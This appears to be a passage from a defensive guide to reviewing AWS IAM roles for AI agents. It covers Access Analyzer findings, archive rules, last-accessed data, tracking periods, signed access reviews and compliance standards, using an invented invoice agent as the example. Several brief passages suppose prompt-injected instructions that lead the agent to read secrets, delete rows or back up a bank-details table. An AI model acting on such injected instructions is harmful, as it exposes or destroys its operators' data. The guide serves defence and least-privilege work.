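AWS rates the four exposure controls as high severity. The second matters most for access, because an outsider who finds a gateway that requires no authorisation can use the permissions of the gateway's execution role without assuming the role. This exposure would not appear in any trust policy. The first control skips runtimes that take their network settings from a capacity provider, a separate resource.

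None of the seven examines the permissions or trust policy of the agent's role. The other 24 concern encryption, networks and the set-up of notebooks and models. If the invoice agent's runtime is on a private network, it passes the standard even though its role can delete every table in the account and a former contractor can assume that role. The standard is worth turning on for what it covers, but its name, AI Security Best Practices, could easily lead a manager to think that a perfect score means the agent's access is safe.

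### How archive rules hide later exposure

Some outside access is intended. AWS advises archiving findings about intended access until no active findings remain, so that any new one must come from a recent change. Archiving removes a finding from the active list but doesn't delete it. An administrator can also write an archive rule, which archives every new finding that matches a filter.

Suppose that, during the invented pilot, somebody grew tired of findings about the contractor and wrote this rule:

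```bash
aws accessanalyzer create-archive-rule --analyzer-name outside-access \
  --rule-name pilot-contractor \
  --filter '{"principal.AWS":{"eq":["444455556666"]}}'
```

The rule was reasonable when it was written, but it also covers every other resource that anyone later shares with that account, including a second agent role or the bank details table. It archives each new finding automatically, so the active list stays empty, which AWS's advice describes as the sign that all is well. A rule for `ci.example.com` would be worse, because it would archive the finding on a role that every customer of the build service can assume.

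Archiving findings one at a time is safer than using an archive rule. If someone later shares the same resource with different permissions or conditions, the analyser creates a new, active finding. Where a rule is necessary, its filter should name both the resource and the principal. Even then, the rule will archive the new finding when someone widens that principal's access to that resource.

A finding archived by hand can stay archived after the reason for archiving it has gone. Somebody rightly archived a finding during the pilot, and it stayed archived when the contractor's work ended because nothing in AWS had changed. The analyser has no record of why the access was acceptable. Changing `ACTIVE` to `ARCHIVED` in the listing command above lists the archived findings on roles, and each one needs an owner who can say whether the reason still holds.

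## Finding unused roles and unused permissions

Whether an agent still needs its role, or a permission in it, depends on what the role has been doing. AWS records the date on which each role last used a service or an action, and calls this last-accessed data. IAM shows this data for one role at a time. Access Analyzer's unused-access analysis checks it for every role in an account or organisation and reports unused roles and permissions as findings. Access Analyzer's external-access findings come from policies alone, because they concern what an outsider could do.

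### What last-accessed data records

The record lists every service that the role's permissions policies allow, with the date of the last attempt to use each one. AWS keeps at least 400 days of this service-level data. The record also gives the date of the last attempt to use individual actions. This action-level data goes back to April 2020 for S3, to April 2021 for IAM, Lambda and EC2 (AWS's virtual machines), and to 23 May 2023 for other services. New activity appears in the console within four hours.

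These commands fetch both levels for the invented invoice agent's role:

```bash
JOB=$(aws iam generate-service-last-accessed-details \
  --arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-agent-role \
  --granularity ACTION_LEVEL --query JobId --output text)

aws iam get-service-last-accessed-details --job-id "$JOB" \
  --query 'ServicesLastAccessed[].{Service:ServiceNamespace,Last:LastAuthenticated,Actions:TrackedActionsLastAccessed[].[ActionName,LastAccessedTime]}'
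```

The result contains dates but no counts, so one request in the past month looks the same as a million. It also doesn't show which bucket or table was used, so a role that is allowed to read every bucket but reads just one appears only as having used S3.

A missing date also needs care, because it may reflect only a short period. According to AWS's *View last accessed information for IAM*, the console labels a service or action with no recorded use "Not accessed in the tracking period". For a role created last week, that label covers only one week.

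The service-level record also counts attempts that AWS refused. For example, a role's own policy might allow access to Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys, while its permissions boundary doesn't. If the agent follows an injected instruction to read a secret, the boundary blocks the request, but Secrets Manager still appears as recently used. AWS recommends checking CloudTrail to see whether a request succeeded.

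Action-level data is narrower. It covers only management events, which are requests that administer a resource, such as creating a table or changing a bucket's policy. It leaves out data events, which read or write what the resource contains. Most of the invoice agent's work consists of data events:

| Action | How CloudTrail classes it | Action-level date |
|---|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` | Data event | None |
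| `s3:PutObject` | Data event | None |
| `dynamodb:PutItem` | Data event | None |
| `bedrock:InvokeModel` | Management event | Only if the action is on AWS's list |

AWS records last-used dates only for listed actions, so a management event may not have one. In July 2025, AWS began to include this information in its machine-readable service files, where a script can look up any action (AWS, 2025). The commands above also show whether AWS tracks an action. The invoice role is allowed to call models, so if `InvokeModel` is missing from the role's list of actions, AWS doesn't track it. This matters little for the invoice role, because `InvokeModel` is its only Bedrock action and the service-level date for Bedrock serves just as well.

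The gap in S3 and DynamoDB matters much more. The analyser can report that the role has never deleted a table or a bucket, since those are management events, but not that it has never deleted a file or a row. If the company removed every action the analyser reported as unused, an agent following an injected instruction could no longer delete the table of supplier bank details, but it could still delete every row in it. To find out which files and rows an agent touches, a company has to turn on data-event logging in CloudTrail for the buckets and tables concerned. AWS leaves this logging off by default and charges for it.

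`iam:PassRole` has no action-level last-accessed date either. An agent may be able to run programs under a stronger role without ever having done so, and unused-access findings won't show this.

### How the analyser turns the record into findings

An administrator creates the analyser with a tracking period, the number of days without use after which it reports access as unused:

```bash
aws accessanalyzer create-analyzer --analyzer-name unused-access \
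  --type ORGANIZATION_UNUSED_ACCESS --region eu-west-1 \
  --configuration '{"unusedAccess":{"unusedAccessAge":90}}'
```

A single unused-access analyser covers all Regions, unlike an external-access analyser. It starts from data that AWS has already collected, so there is no 90-day wait for results. In AWS's November 2023 launch post, *IAM Access Analyzer updates*, the first findings appeared within a minute.

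The analyser produces two kinds of finding on roles. An unused-role finding identifies a role with no activity in the tracking period. An unused-permissions finding lists the services and tracked actions that an active role's policies allow but the role hasn't used. Other findings cover IAM users' passwords and access keys.

One finding can cover a lot of access. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer simplifies inspection of unused access in your organization* shows a single finding that lists 148 actions on RDS, AWS's relational database service, that the role hadn't used for 200 days, along with unused actions in EC2, S3 and DynamoDB. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of excess access, since a role with two unused actions and a role with 2,000 can each produce one finding.

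Some roles and permissions never produce findings:

- **Service-linked roles.** The analyser skips them, and AWS doesn't charge for them.
- **Untracked actions.** The analyser can report a whole service as unused, but within a service the role does use, it reports only the actions on AWS's list.
- **Access through other policies.** Last-accessed data covers only what the role's own policies allow. If a bucket policy lets the agent read a bucket, that access doesn't appear.
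- **Recent permissions.** The analyser judges only permissions that have existed for the whole tracking period, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. With a period of 365 days, it reports nothing about a pilot that began and ended within the past eight months. Many agent roles are probably younger than a year.
- **Excluded roles.** An administrator can exclude roles by tag. An exclusion with a tag key and no value covers every role that has the key, so excluding `agent-id` would drop every tagged agent role. Anyone who can put an exclusion tag on a role can also hide it, so the company should protect that tag as it protects the other five.

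### The paid analyser and the one in Security Hub

Security Hub, AWS's console for security findings, has included its own unused-access analysis since 20 May 2026. When an organisation enables Security Hub, AWS creates an analyser in each member account (AWS, 2026). Security Hub is a newer service than Security Hub CSPM, which runs IAM.24.

| | Analyser the company creates | Analyser in Security Hub |
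|---|---|---|
| Tracking period | 1 to 365 days | 90 days, fixed |
| Scope | An account or the organisation, minus excluded accounts and tags | Every role and user in each account with Security Hub |
| Known exceptions | Archive rules or tag exclusions | Automation rules in Security Hub |
| Can the company change or delete it? | Yes | No, unless it turns Security Hub off |
| Price | $0.20 per role or user per month | Part of the Essentials plan |
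| Cost of 120 roles | $24 a month, $288 a year | About $3.60 a month, plus the plan's charges for other resources |

The $0.20 comes from AWS's *Monitoring and optimizing the cost of the unused access analyzer*. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate set of data centres, AWS lists a price just under 20 pence per role, or £23.68 a month for 120 roles. AWS charges for each analyser separately, when a company sets it up and then on the first of each month. A second analyser over the same 120 roles doubles the bill, and deleting and recreating one means paying for the analysis again. The 120 should also include every other role and user in the accounts covered. An analyser can exclude roles with a given tag but can't cover only those roles, so keeping agents in their own accounts saves money here as well.

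AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes the built-in version as available "at no additional cost", which is true for companies that already pay for Security Hub. The Essentials plan charges by resource unit. According to AWS, one unit covers 125 roles or users, or one virtual machine, or 12 Lambda functions, or 18 container images, and costs $3.75 a month in its US example. If the accounts with the 120 roles also have 20 virtual machines, 60 functions and 90 images, the total is about 31 units, or $116 a month. That price includes many other checks, but a company that wants only unused-access findings would do better with its own analyser.

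Findings from Security Hub's version are also harder to suppress, because its analyser accepts no archive rules, as Akaike (2026) found in a test published in September 2026, *Security Hub automatically creates IAM Access Analyzer unused analyzers*. The unwanted findings concerned roles that AWS's own account-management tools need but seldom use. Akaike suppressed them with an automation rule that matched part of the role's name in the finding's title. The rule was working by the next day, but such a rule would also suppress findings on any later role whose name contains the same text.

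When Security Hub reports that a resource is exposed, it can include unused permissions as context. AWS lists this feature for virtual machines, Lambda functions, two container services and IAM users, but not for AgentCore. Both the unused-role and unused-permissions findings in Akaike's sample output had Low severity, so findings need to be sorted by the `risk-tier` tag to put high-risk agent roles first.

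### Choosing the tracking period

A short period reports excess early but also reports access that an agent needs and seldom uses. The size of this error is easy to estimate. Suppose an agent needs a permission at random moments, on average once every 90 days. The chance that it makes no use of the permission in T days is

exp(−T / 90)

For a role with five such permissions, each used independently of the others, the chance that at least one looks unused is

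1 − (1 − exp(−T / 90))⁵

| Tracking period | One permission looks unused on a given day | At least one of five does | False findings per permission per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 37% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 180 days | 14% | 52% | 0.5 |
| 365 days | 1.7% | 8% | 0.07 |

The last column assumes an analyser that runs all year and reports the permission each time a gap between uses exceeds T. The agent uses the permission about four times a year (365/90), and a fraction exp(−T/90) of the gaps exceed T. When T is 90 days, that gives roughly three false alarms every two years for each permission. Security Hub rechecks its findings every 24 hours and closes a finding when the agent uses the access again. A finding that has opened and closed twice is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent needs the permission.

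The chance of an error at 90 days is 90% if the agent uses the five permissions independently. It falls to 37% if the agent uses them all together in one rare task, because they then look unused at the same time.

A role used only by a job that runs on the first day of each quarter goes unused for 90 to 92 days at a time, so a 90-day analyser may report it for a day or two each quarter and then withdraw the finding. Even the longest period AWS allows, 365 days, can be too short for a yearly job. If the job runs on the first working day of January, the gap between runs will exceed 365 days in some years.

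These errors can be rare among the permissions listed and still affect most roles. Suppose a role has 100 tracked permissions, and the agent needs only five of them, each about once every 90 days. On a typical day, an analyser that looks back 90 days lists all 95 unnecessary permissions as unused, along with about two of the necessary ones, so roughly 98% of the list is right. Yet a builder who removes everything on the list has about a 90% chance of breaking something, and the list doesn't show which permissions the agent still needs.

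A longer period also leaves real excess in place for longer. If the invoice agent retired tomorrow, a 365-day analyser would report its role 275 days later than a 90-day one, and the contractor could assume the role throughout. People are also less likely to watch an abandoned role's logs.

A company can get most of both advantages because the record includes dates. In one of Akaike's sample findings, Security Hub reported a role on 25 May 2026 that was last used on 21 November 2025, 185 days earlier. A reviewer using a 90-day analyser can therefore treat 95 days of idleness differently from 300. IAM's own report on services covers at least 400 days, so it would show a yearly run that the analyser would miss.

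Ninety days therefore seems the better setting wherever a person reads the findings. That much time without use is enough to justify removing tracked actions that destroy resources or change who has access, because removing one by mistake usually causes one failed run, while keeping it could lead to the loss of a database. For other permissions, the finding is a reason to ask the owner. A period of 365 days suits a company that wants a program to remove access automatically, if it accepts that roles younger than a year will not appear.

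### Testing a period against a company's own logs

The assumption of one use every 90 days is only an illustration, and real agents will differ. A company with enough CloudTrail history can measure its own error by pretending that it trimmed a role in the past. Let W be the permissions the role used in a window of T days, and L the permissions it used in the months after the window. Then

- L − W contains the permissions that trimming would have wrongly removed.
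- W − L contains the ones that trimming would have kept and the agent didn't use again.

Extending the window further back can only move permissions from the unused set to the used set. If the invented invoice agent last ran its archive job five months ago, you would keep the permission for that job with a six-month window but remove it with a three-month one. The test needs data events for this agent, because three of its four actions are data events.

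Research on real AWS logs supports using them this way, though it predates agents. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) used 4.7 million AWS log events to generate attribute-based policies, which grant access based on properties of the user, the resource and the request rather than a fixed role. These policies granted less unnecessary access than a role-based approach and also withheld less necessary access. Looking further back in the logs withholds less necessary access but grants more that is unnecessary, whereas the more precise policies reduced both errors. That is a reason to limit the invoice agent to one bucket and one table before deciding whether to look back 90 or 180 days.

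### What is different about agents

A conventional program's calls change when somebody changes the code, but an agent's calls also depend on its model and prompt. If the finance team adds a line asking the invoice agent to check for duplicate invoices, the agent may start to query the table. A new model may do the same task with different calls and stop using some permissions. After either change, the earlier record no longer reliably shows which permissions the agent uses.

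After an agent's prompt or model changes, a permission that only the old version used still looks used until the tracking period has passed, and one that the new version needs may look unused because that version is only a week old. If a team changes models every two months, a 365-day window combines data from about six versions of the agent. Last-accessed data doesn't record the agent's version, so a reviewer needs the dates of prompt and model changes from the release system and should discount evidence from before the latest change. The log test will also give misleading results if its window spans a model change.

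Shared roles cause a different problem, because activity is recorded for the role and not for each agent. If three agents share a role and two have been retired, the third keeps the role active and no unused-role finding appears. The unused-permissions finding may still list the permissions that only the retired agents needed. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) suggests how much excess access sharing may hide. It measured serverless applications, which are built from small functions like those on Lambda. The over-privilege ratio was 3.60 where each function had its own policy and 95.94 where one policy served all functions. The study covers functions, not agents, and developers who write one policy for everything may be careless in other ways too, but the gap is so wide that sharing probably accounts for a good part of it. In the same study, 18.8% of applications had unneeded permissions that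 could let an attacker gain further access.

Monitoring can also make a role look needed when it isn't. Suppose the company retires the invoice agent but forgets the scheduled check that sends it a test PDF every morning. The role still reads the PDF, calls the model and writes a row, so the last-accessed data would show today's date for S3, Bedrock and DynamoDB, just as it would for real work. The simplest way to tell the difference is to look at the output, for example whether the table has received any row for a real supplier in the past month. The contractor's use of the role would also make it look needed.

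Finally, a recent last-accessed date doesn't show that the agent should have the permission. The agent may have picked a more privileged tool than it needed, or an attacker may have steered it. If an injected instruction makes the invoice agent create a backup of the bank details table, the attack itself removes `dynamodb:CreateBackup` from the list of unused actions. For a high-risk agent, it is worth comparing the used actions with the `purpose` tag as well as reviewing the unused ones. If a new used action appears and no prompt or model change explains it, it is worth investigating in CloudTrail.

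### When to call a role stale

Disuse and a missing agent or purpose can each make a role stale, but they need separate evidence, because a health check can hide a missing agent and a rare job can look like disuse. One call supplies most of the facts:

```bash
aws iam get-role --role-name invoice-agent-role \
  --query 'Role.{Created:CreateDate,LastUsed:RoleLastUsed.LastUsedDate,Tags:Tags}'
```

A role's tags give its agent, owner and review date. The list of the agents themselves, compiled Region by Region, shows whether that agent still exists.

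| Signal | What it establishes alone | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No use in the tracking period | The record shows no requests from the role in that time | The role is new, its job is rare, or it exists for emergencies |
| No agent with that `agent-id` | No agent in the Regions searched has that identifier | The tag is wrong, the team recreated the agent, or the agent runs on ordinary compute |
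| No owner in the staff directory | Nobody is answering for the role | The owner left, and the agent is working normally |
| Past its `review-by` date | Nobody has renewed the date | The reviewer is late |

Only the first two signals relate directly to staleness. A role with no owner or an overdue review may still be used every hour, and deleting it for either reason would cause an outage. The other two signals do affect how long to wait before deleting a role, since one that fails on all four is unlikely to have anyone who will object.

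The first two signals are most useful together:

| | Agent exists | No agent found |
|---|---|---|
| **Role used recently** | Active. Check that the use is real work | Something other than the known agent is using the role. Investigate at once |
| **Role not used** | A rare job, a broken agent or an emergency role. Ask the owner | Stale, once the list of agents has covered every Region and ordinary compute |

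The top right cell is the most worrying of the four, and a search for idle roles misses it. The activity there could come from a forgotten health check, an agent missing from the list, or an outsider whom the trust policy still lets in. The last would have happened in the invoice case if the company had retired the agent and the contractor had kept using its role.

Emergency roles may sit idle for years by design, so how to handle them needs to be decided in advance. AWS gives the example of an archive rule that hides unused-access findings for a role called `DisasterRecoveryRole`. But an archive rule keeps hiding findings even after the reason for it no longer applies. An early date in the role's `review-by` tag is a better safeguard, because it sends the role back to an owner for review whether or not anyone has used it.

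## Reviewing and certifying each role's access

In an access certification, a named person resolves the questions about a role that remain after checking findings, usage dates and other AWS records, then confirms, reduces or withdraws the role's access and signs the decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends combining these reviews with automated analysis. Analysis alone produces findings that no one acts on, and manual reviews happen too seldom to catch new excess in time.

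### What a person adds

A program that removes unused access would revoke the hypothetical invoice agent's permission to write archive files, but the finance systems lead knows that the next archive run is in November. Config might report that somebody widened a role's policy on Tuesday, but only the people who work on the agent know whether they planned the change.

A person can also judge whether the company still wants the agent's work. An agent may run every day and use all its permissions to fill a table that nobody has read since the company changed its accounting software, and the role's usage data would not show that this access is no longer needed.

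### One review from start to finish

The review starts with an evidence sheet, which a scheduled script can compile:

| Item | Where it comes from | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The `owner` tag and the staff directory | Is this still the right person? |
| Purpose | The `purpose` tag | Does the company still want this done? |
| Effective access | The role's policies, less what its boundary and the organisation's limits remove | Does the purpose need all of it? |
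| Findings | Access Analyzer and Config, including archived findings | Does the reason for archiving still hold? |
| Usage | Last-accessed data and CloudTrail | Will the agent soon need anything it hasn't used? Does any use look odd? |
| Changes since the last review | Policies, tools, prompt and model | Did somebody plan each one? |

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, used interviews to study how organisations review access. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the policy.

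The sheet should describe the access in words as well as in JSON. Vatsa and colleagues tested summaries with 41 graduate students and software engineers, who rated their own AWS experience at about 3 out of 5, and found that the summaries helped. A finance lead would probably struggle more with the JSON than those participants did.

Access Analyzer can fill in part of the last row by comparing each policy with the version that the reviewer signed last time:

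```bash
aws accessanalyzer check-no-new-access \
  --existing-policy-document file://signed-policy.json \
  --new-policy-document file://current-policy.json \
  --policy-type IDENTITY_POLICY
```

The builder should supply facts but not decide alone, because builders find out about missing permissions but not about unneeded ones. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, calls for separation of duties (control AC-5) to make it harder for one person to abuse access without an accomplice. The owner can judge the role's purpose, and a security engineer can judge its permissions. Both should sign for a high-risk role. The owner's signature may be enough for a low-risk role if the owner didn't build the agent.

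Each item on the sheet gets its own decision. The reviewer can keep the access, reduce it to fewer actions or resources, or withdraw it, which may mean one permission, one outsider's right to assume the role, or the whole role. The reviewer can also grant a time-limited exception for access that ought to go but can't go yet. Exceptions tend to become permanent unless they end by themselves. Suppose a software supplier has to assume an agent role until 16 October to repair a fault. A condition in the trust policy makes the date binding:

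```json
"Condition": {
  "DateLessThan": { "aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-17T00:00:00Z" }
}
```

AWS refuses to start new sessions from midnight UTC at the end of that day, but existing sessions last until their credentials expire. The same condition in a permissions policy also blocks requests from existing sessions. For tasks that occasionally need extra access, AWS recommends just-in-time access, where a workflow grants the permission for one operation and then revokes it, so no standing exception is needed.

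The signed record should contain the evidence sheet as the reviewer saw it, the decision and reason for each item, a deadline for making the changes, and a copy of the policies the reviewer approved. Without that copy, nobody can tell later whether the signature covers the policy now in force. An approval under the reviewer's own login usually works as a signature if nobody can edit the record afterwards. The next review should begin by checking that the changes were made.

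### How often, and what brings a review forward

AWS's guidance for agents mentions several intervals. AWS advises a weekly look at Access Analyzer's findings and formal reviews at a frequency that depends on risk, while its guidance on least privilege adds a quarterly check for drift. It doesn't explain how these fit together, but they make sense as layers:

| When | Who | What they look at | Result |
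|---|---|---|---|
| Within minutes or hours | Security team | Changes to policies, roles and boundaries | Expected, or investigate |
| Weekly | Security team | New findings | A change ticket or an archived finding |
| Quarterly | Security and platform teams | Drift across all roles | Tickets, and roles to review early |
| By risk tier | Owner and security engineer | One role's whole evidence sheet | A signed decision |

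Under this interpretation, someone checks a low-risk role for drift four times a year but certifies its access only once. The weekly triage should use the `risk-tier` tag rather than severity labels.

A role should be reviewed ahead of schedule when its agent gets a new tool or model, or when its owner leaves. A new tool usually needs new permissions and may make old ones unnecessary, and a new model makes past usage weaker evidence of what the agent needs. The release system records tool and model changes, so it can open those reviews automatically. The staff directory can open one when an owner leaves.

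For policy changes, AWS recommends Config rules that send an alert through EventBridge, its service for routing events. But a Config rule raises an alert only when a change breaks the rule, and the invoice agent's policy passes the ready-made rule that AWS names as an example, the one for administrator access. An EventBridge rule on the requests themselves reports every change:

```json
{
  "source": ["aws.iam"],
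  "detail-type": ["AWS API Call via CloudTrail"],
  "detail": {
    "eventName": [
      "PutRolePolicy", "AttachRolePolicy",
      "CreatePolicyVersion", "SetDefaultPolicyVersion",
      "UpdateAssumeRolePolicy",
      "PutRolePermissionsBoundary", "DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary"
    ]
  }
}
```

The rule has to be in the US East (N. Virginia) Region, where AWS delivers IAM events. An owner can usually answer such an alert in a minute, and an unexpected change goes to a full review.

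### The load for 120 roles

Take an invented fleet of 120 agent roles and allow 20 minutes for each review:

| Tier | Roles | Reviews of each per year | Reviews | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 12 | 180 | 60 |
| Medium | 35 | 4 | 140 | 47 |
| Low | 70 | 1 | 70 | 23 |
| **Total by risk** | 120 | | **390** | **130** |
| **All quarterly** | 120 | 4 | **480** | **160** |

Reviewing by risk saves a modest 30 hours. Its larger effect is to give the 15 high-risk roles 46% of the review time instead of 12.5%. The drawback is that excess access in low-risk roles lasts longer. Excess that appears at a random moment waits six months on average for a yearly review, compared with six weeks for a quarterly one, and a high-risk role misclassified as low-risk could wait a year. The quarterly drift check should therefore also cover whether any low-risk role has gained write access to production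 data.

Twenty minutes is a guess, but doubling it would double both totals and leave their ratio unchanged. One early review per role each year would add 40 hours to either total.

A reviewer who repeats the same review of a role twelve times a year may start approving it carelessly. For the high-risk roles, a company could do a full review each quarter and check only the changes in the other eight months. If each short review took five minutes, reviewing those roles would take 30 hours a year instead of 60, and reviewing the whole fleet would take 100.

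### Which changes to look at first

When many agents are under development, analysts also need to decide which alerts on policy changes to look at first. In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) tested whether knowing how a change came about, as well as what it allows, helps with this. The data are 534 observations from controlled runs in one AWS test account, covering 13 kinds of scenario, such as attaching a stronger policy or removing a boundary. Each observation has a reference score, from 4.6 to 53.9, for how urgently an analyst should look at it.

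Elsharkawy trained three versions of a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that an analyst can see what raised a score. All predictions are for policies whose earlier and later versions the model had not seen in training. Thirty of the observations counted as high priority:

| What the model knows | Average error | Rank correlation with the reference | High-priority cases in the top 25 | In the top 50 |
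|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 4.89 | 0.40 | 20 | 23 |
| The policy and its surroundings, such as other admin roles | 4.53 | 0.57 | 20 | 30 |
| The same, and behaviour from CloudTrail | 1.27 | 0.97 | 24 | 28 |

In 207 pairs of observations, the policy and surroundings were the same and only the behaviour differed. The full model ranked the suspicious member higher in 200 pairs (96.6%). In one pair, attaching `AdministratorAccess` scored 16.3 when it was done through the console with multi-factor authentication, and 24.1 when it was done from an unfamiliar program without that authentication, after failed attempts to list IAM details.

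These results are weaker than they look, because the reference scores came from an algorithm, not human analysts, and it took account of unfamiliar sign-ins and the timing of activity. A model with behavioural data could therefore learn much of the scoring formula, while a model with only the policy could not. The policy-only model scored 0% on the pairs because it gave both members of each pair the same score. In the top 50, the model without behavioural data did slightly better. The study shows that behaviour can be added to a ranking in a readable way, but not that people would make better decisions with it.

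The model underestimated the risk from attackers who spaced out their calls, and overestimated it for administrators doing legitimate maintenance with unfamiliar command-line tools. It could easily make the second mistake with a coding agent that uses a builder's credentials. A company can get much of the model's benefit from a simple rule, which is to look first at changes to high-risk roles that grant new access and didn't come through the deployment role.

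### What outside standards require

Auditors ask for access reviews because several standards require them. The main requirements that bear on non-human accounts are these:

| Standard | Requirement | How often |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-2(j) | Review accounts against the organisation's own account rules | The organisation decides |
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-2(3) | Disable accounts that have expired, have no user, break policy or have been inactive | The organisation sets the periods |
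| NIST SP 800-53, AC-6(7) | Review privileges "to validate the need for such privileges", and remove them if necessary | The organisation decides |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, 7.2.5 | Give application and system accounts only the privileges they need to operate | Not a review |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1, 7.2.5.1 | Review the access of those accounts and deal with anything inappropriate | As the organisation's risk analysis under 12.3.1 sets |
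| ISO/IEC 27001:2022, A.5.18 | Access rights must be "provisioned, reviewed, modified and removed" under the organisation's policy | As that policy sets |

These requirements don't mention AI agents, but they are broad enough to cover agent roles. NIST lists service accounts among the account types AC-2 covers, and it applies least privilege to processes as well as people. Under AC-2(h), the organisation must notify account managers within a set time when it no longer needs an account or when a user leaves or transfers. NIST exempts accounts of last resort from automatic disabling, which supports keeping an idle emergency role if someone reviews it.

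PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, is the most specific, and it matters for agents that can reach cardholder data. WithPCI's *7.2.5 All application and system accounts and related access privileges* gives the least-privilege rule. WithPCI's *7.2.5.1 All access by application and system accounts and related access privileges* gives the review rule, which ends "Management acknowledges that access remains appropriate." A list of findings with no signature would not meet that requirement. The review rule took effect on 31 March 2025, according to BDO's *PCI DSS V4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis*. People's accounts must be reviewed at least every six months under requirement 7.2.4, as quoted by myctrl.tools, but for non-human accounts the company chooses the interval and has to justify it. A yearly review of low-risk roles can therefore comply, though a role that reaches card data would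 seldom count as low-risk.

The ISO 27001 wording in the table comes from AuditFront's *ISO 27001 A.5.18*. According to ISMS.online, the related control A.5.15 covers non-human entities such as devices and services. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* matches A.5.15 and A.5.18 to NIST's AC-2 and AC-6, so a company can usually use one signed record for both standards.

### How well reviewers do

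A company can meet all these requirements and still remove almost no excess access. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2% of the authorisations they looked at. Ten experts interviewed for the paper estimated, on average, that 22.8% of authorisations in mid-sized and large organisations were unneeded. If both figures applied to one company with 1,000 authorisations, the review would remove 12 and leave at least 216 of the 228 unneeded ones. The figures come from different sources and the second is an estimate, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

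Reviewers do much better when they have good information. In the same study, 102 students each reviewed 160 permissions in an invented marketing department. Half were excessive, and a one-page description of each team's work was enough to decide every case. The researchers assigned the students at random to one of three versions of the form, in which every answer started as "accept", every answer started as "reject", or nothing was selected. The counts below follow from the average removals and accuracy reported for each group:

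| Starting answer | Excessive permissions left, of 80 | Needed permissions removed, of 80 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 21 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 16 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Reviewers who started with a blank form missed a quarter of the excess, even with a clear description and no colleagues to upset. Real reviews are harder because when a reviewer wrongly removes access, someone soon complains and the reviewer alone is blamed, while a wrong approval goes unnoticed and earlier approvers share the responsibility. No colleague takes it personally when an agent loses access, but someone still has to deal with the failed run.

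Time spent didn't predict quality overall, but the fastest students did worse. The six who finished in six minutes or less averaged 77% accuracy, with equal weight given to keeping needed access and withholding unneeded access. Leaving every permission as it was would have scored 87%. Two students gave the same answer to everything.

Better review interfaces seem to improve speed more than accuracy. Jaferian and colleagues built one called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial systems in a study of 340 people. It made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, more accurate in one and less accurate in another.

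### Reducing reviewers' errors

One remedy is to make removal the default. In the experiment by Baumer and colleagues, starting every answer at "reject" led to about five more correct removals per reviewer and five more wrong ones. One student who rejected everything accounted for some of the wrong removals. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Of the permissions each reviewer kept, an average of 22.9% were excess in the reject group, against 21.0% in the group whose answers started blank. Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which sells the review software the students used, though the results do little to promote this feature.

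That trade is good for actions like `dynamodb:DeleteTable` but bad for permissions the agent uses daily. A form could therefore start at "remove" only for unused permissions that destroy resources or change who has access. The researchers also regrouped the answers and found that excess made up 17.8% of what reviewers kept when the starting answer was right, and 23.8% when it was wrong. A starting answer taken from the analyser's evidence should help reviewers, but it will mislead them when the analyser is wrong.

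A stricter version lets access lapse unless somebody renews it, as the dated condition does. None of these experiments tested this approach. It would remove access when a reviewer never replies, but it could also cause an outage when a reviewer is on holiday. It therefore suits exceptions better than an agent's daily permissions.

The evidence for small review batches is weaker. Baumer and colleagues interviewed experts who expected benefits from splitting reviews into meaningful groups, and longer reviews went with more frustration in their experiment, but they didn't test batch size. The analyst firm KuppingerCole also advises smaller reviews. For an agent role, the useful way to group permissions is by kind of action. A reviewer can answer "Does the invoice agent need to delete anything?" without reading every S3 and DynamoDB action that deletes something.

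Compulsory explanations are easy to evade. One of the experts had required a note for each authorisation, and "one user just put question marks for every note". Asking reviewers to rate their own performance may be more useful. The students' self-ratings matched their accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), though managers who have to sign may be less frank.

Planted errors can show whether reviewers are reading the evidence sheets. The person who runs the reviews adds an unneeded permission to a few sheets, but never to the roles themselves, and corrects each sheet before the reviewer signs it. This provides some known answers for scoring a review, which nobody has outside a laboratory. Neither group of researchers tested the method, but their figures help to interpret the results. A careful reviewer who misses a quarter of the excess will miss at least one of four planted errors 68%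 of the time, and all four only 0.4% of the time. One miss is therefore little evidence of carelessness, but a reviewer who misses all four almost certainly isn't reading the sheets.

### The invoice agent's review

The finance systems lead set the invented role's `review-by` tag to 31 January 2027, which is too late for a high-risk role on a monthly schedule. The change of owner also calls for an early review, so the lead and a security engineer meet on 5 October 2026. The contractor who built the agent has left and can't explain the original design. The company began logging data events for all its buckets and tables in July, so the sheet shows what the agent has read and written since then:

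| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `s3:*` on every bucket. The agent has only read incoming PDFs since July, and the newest archive file dates from May | Reduce to reading incoming files and writing archive files in one bucket | The next archive run is in November |
| `dynamodb:*` on every table. The agent has only written rows to the invoice table | Reduce to `dynamodb:PutItem` on that table | Its purpose needs nothing else |
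| `bedrock:InvokeModel` on every model. The agent has called one | Reduce to that model | A new model would trigger a review anyway |
| Account `444455556666` can assume the role. CloudTrail shows no use in 90 days | Withdraw | The contractor's work is over |
| AgentCore can assume the role without a source account | Keep, with the source conditions added | The agent runs there |

The lead asks to keep `dynamodb:Query` as well, because finance may want the agent to check for duplicate invoices next year. The engineer refuses because the agent doesn't do that job yet, and the company can add the permission in minutes when it reviews the new prompt.

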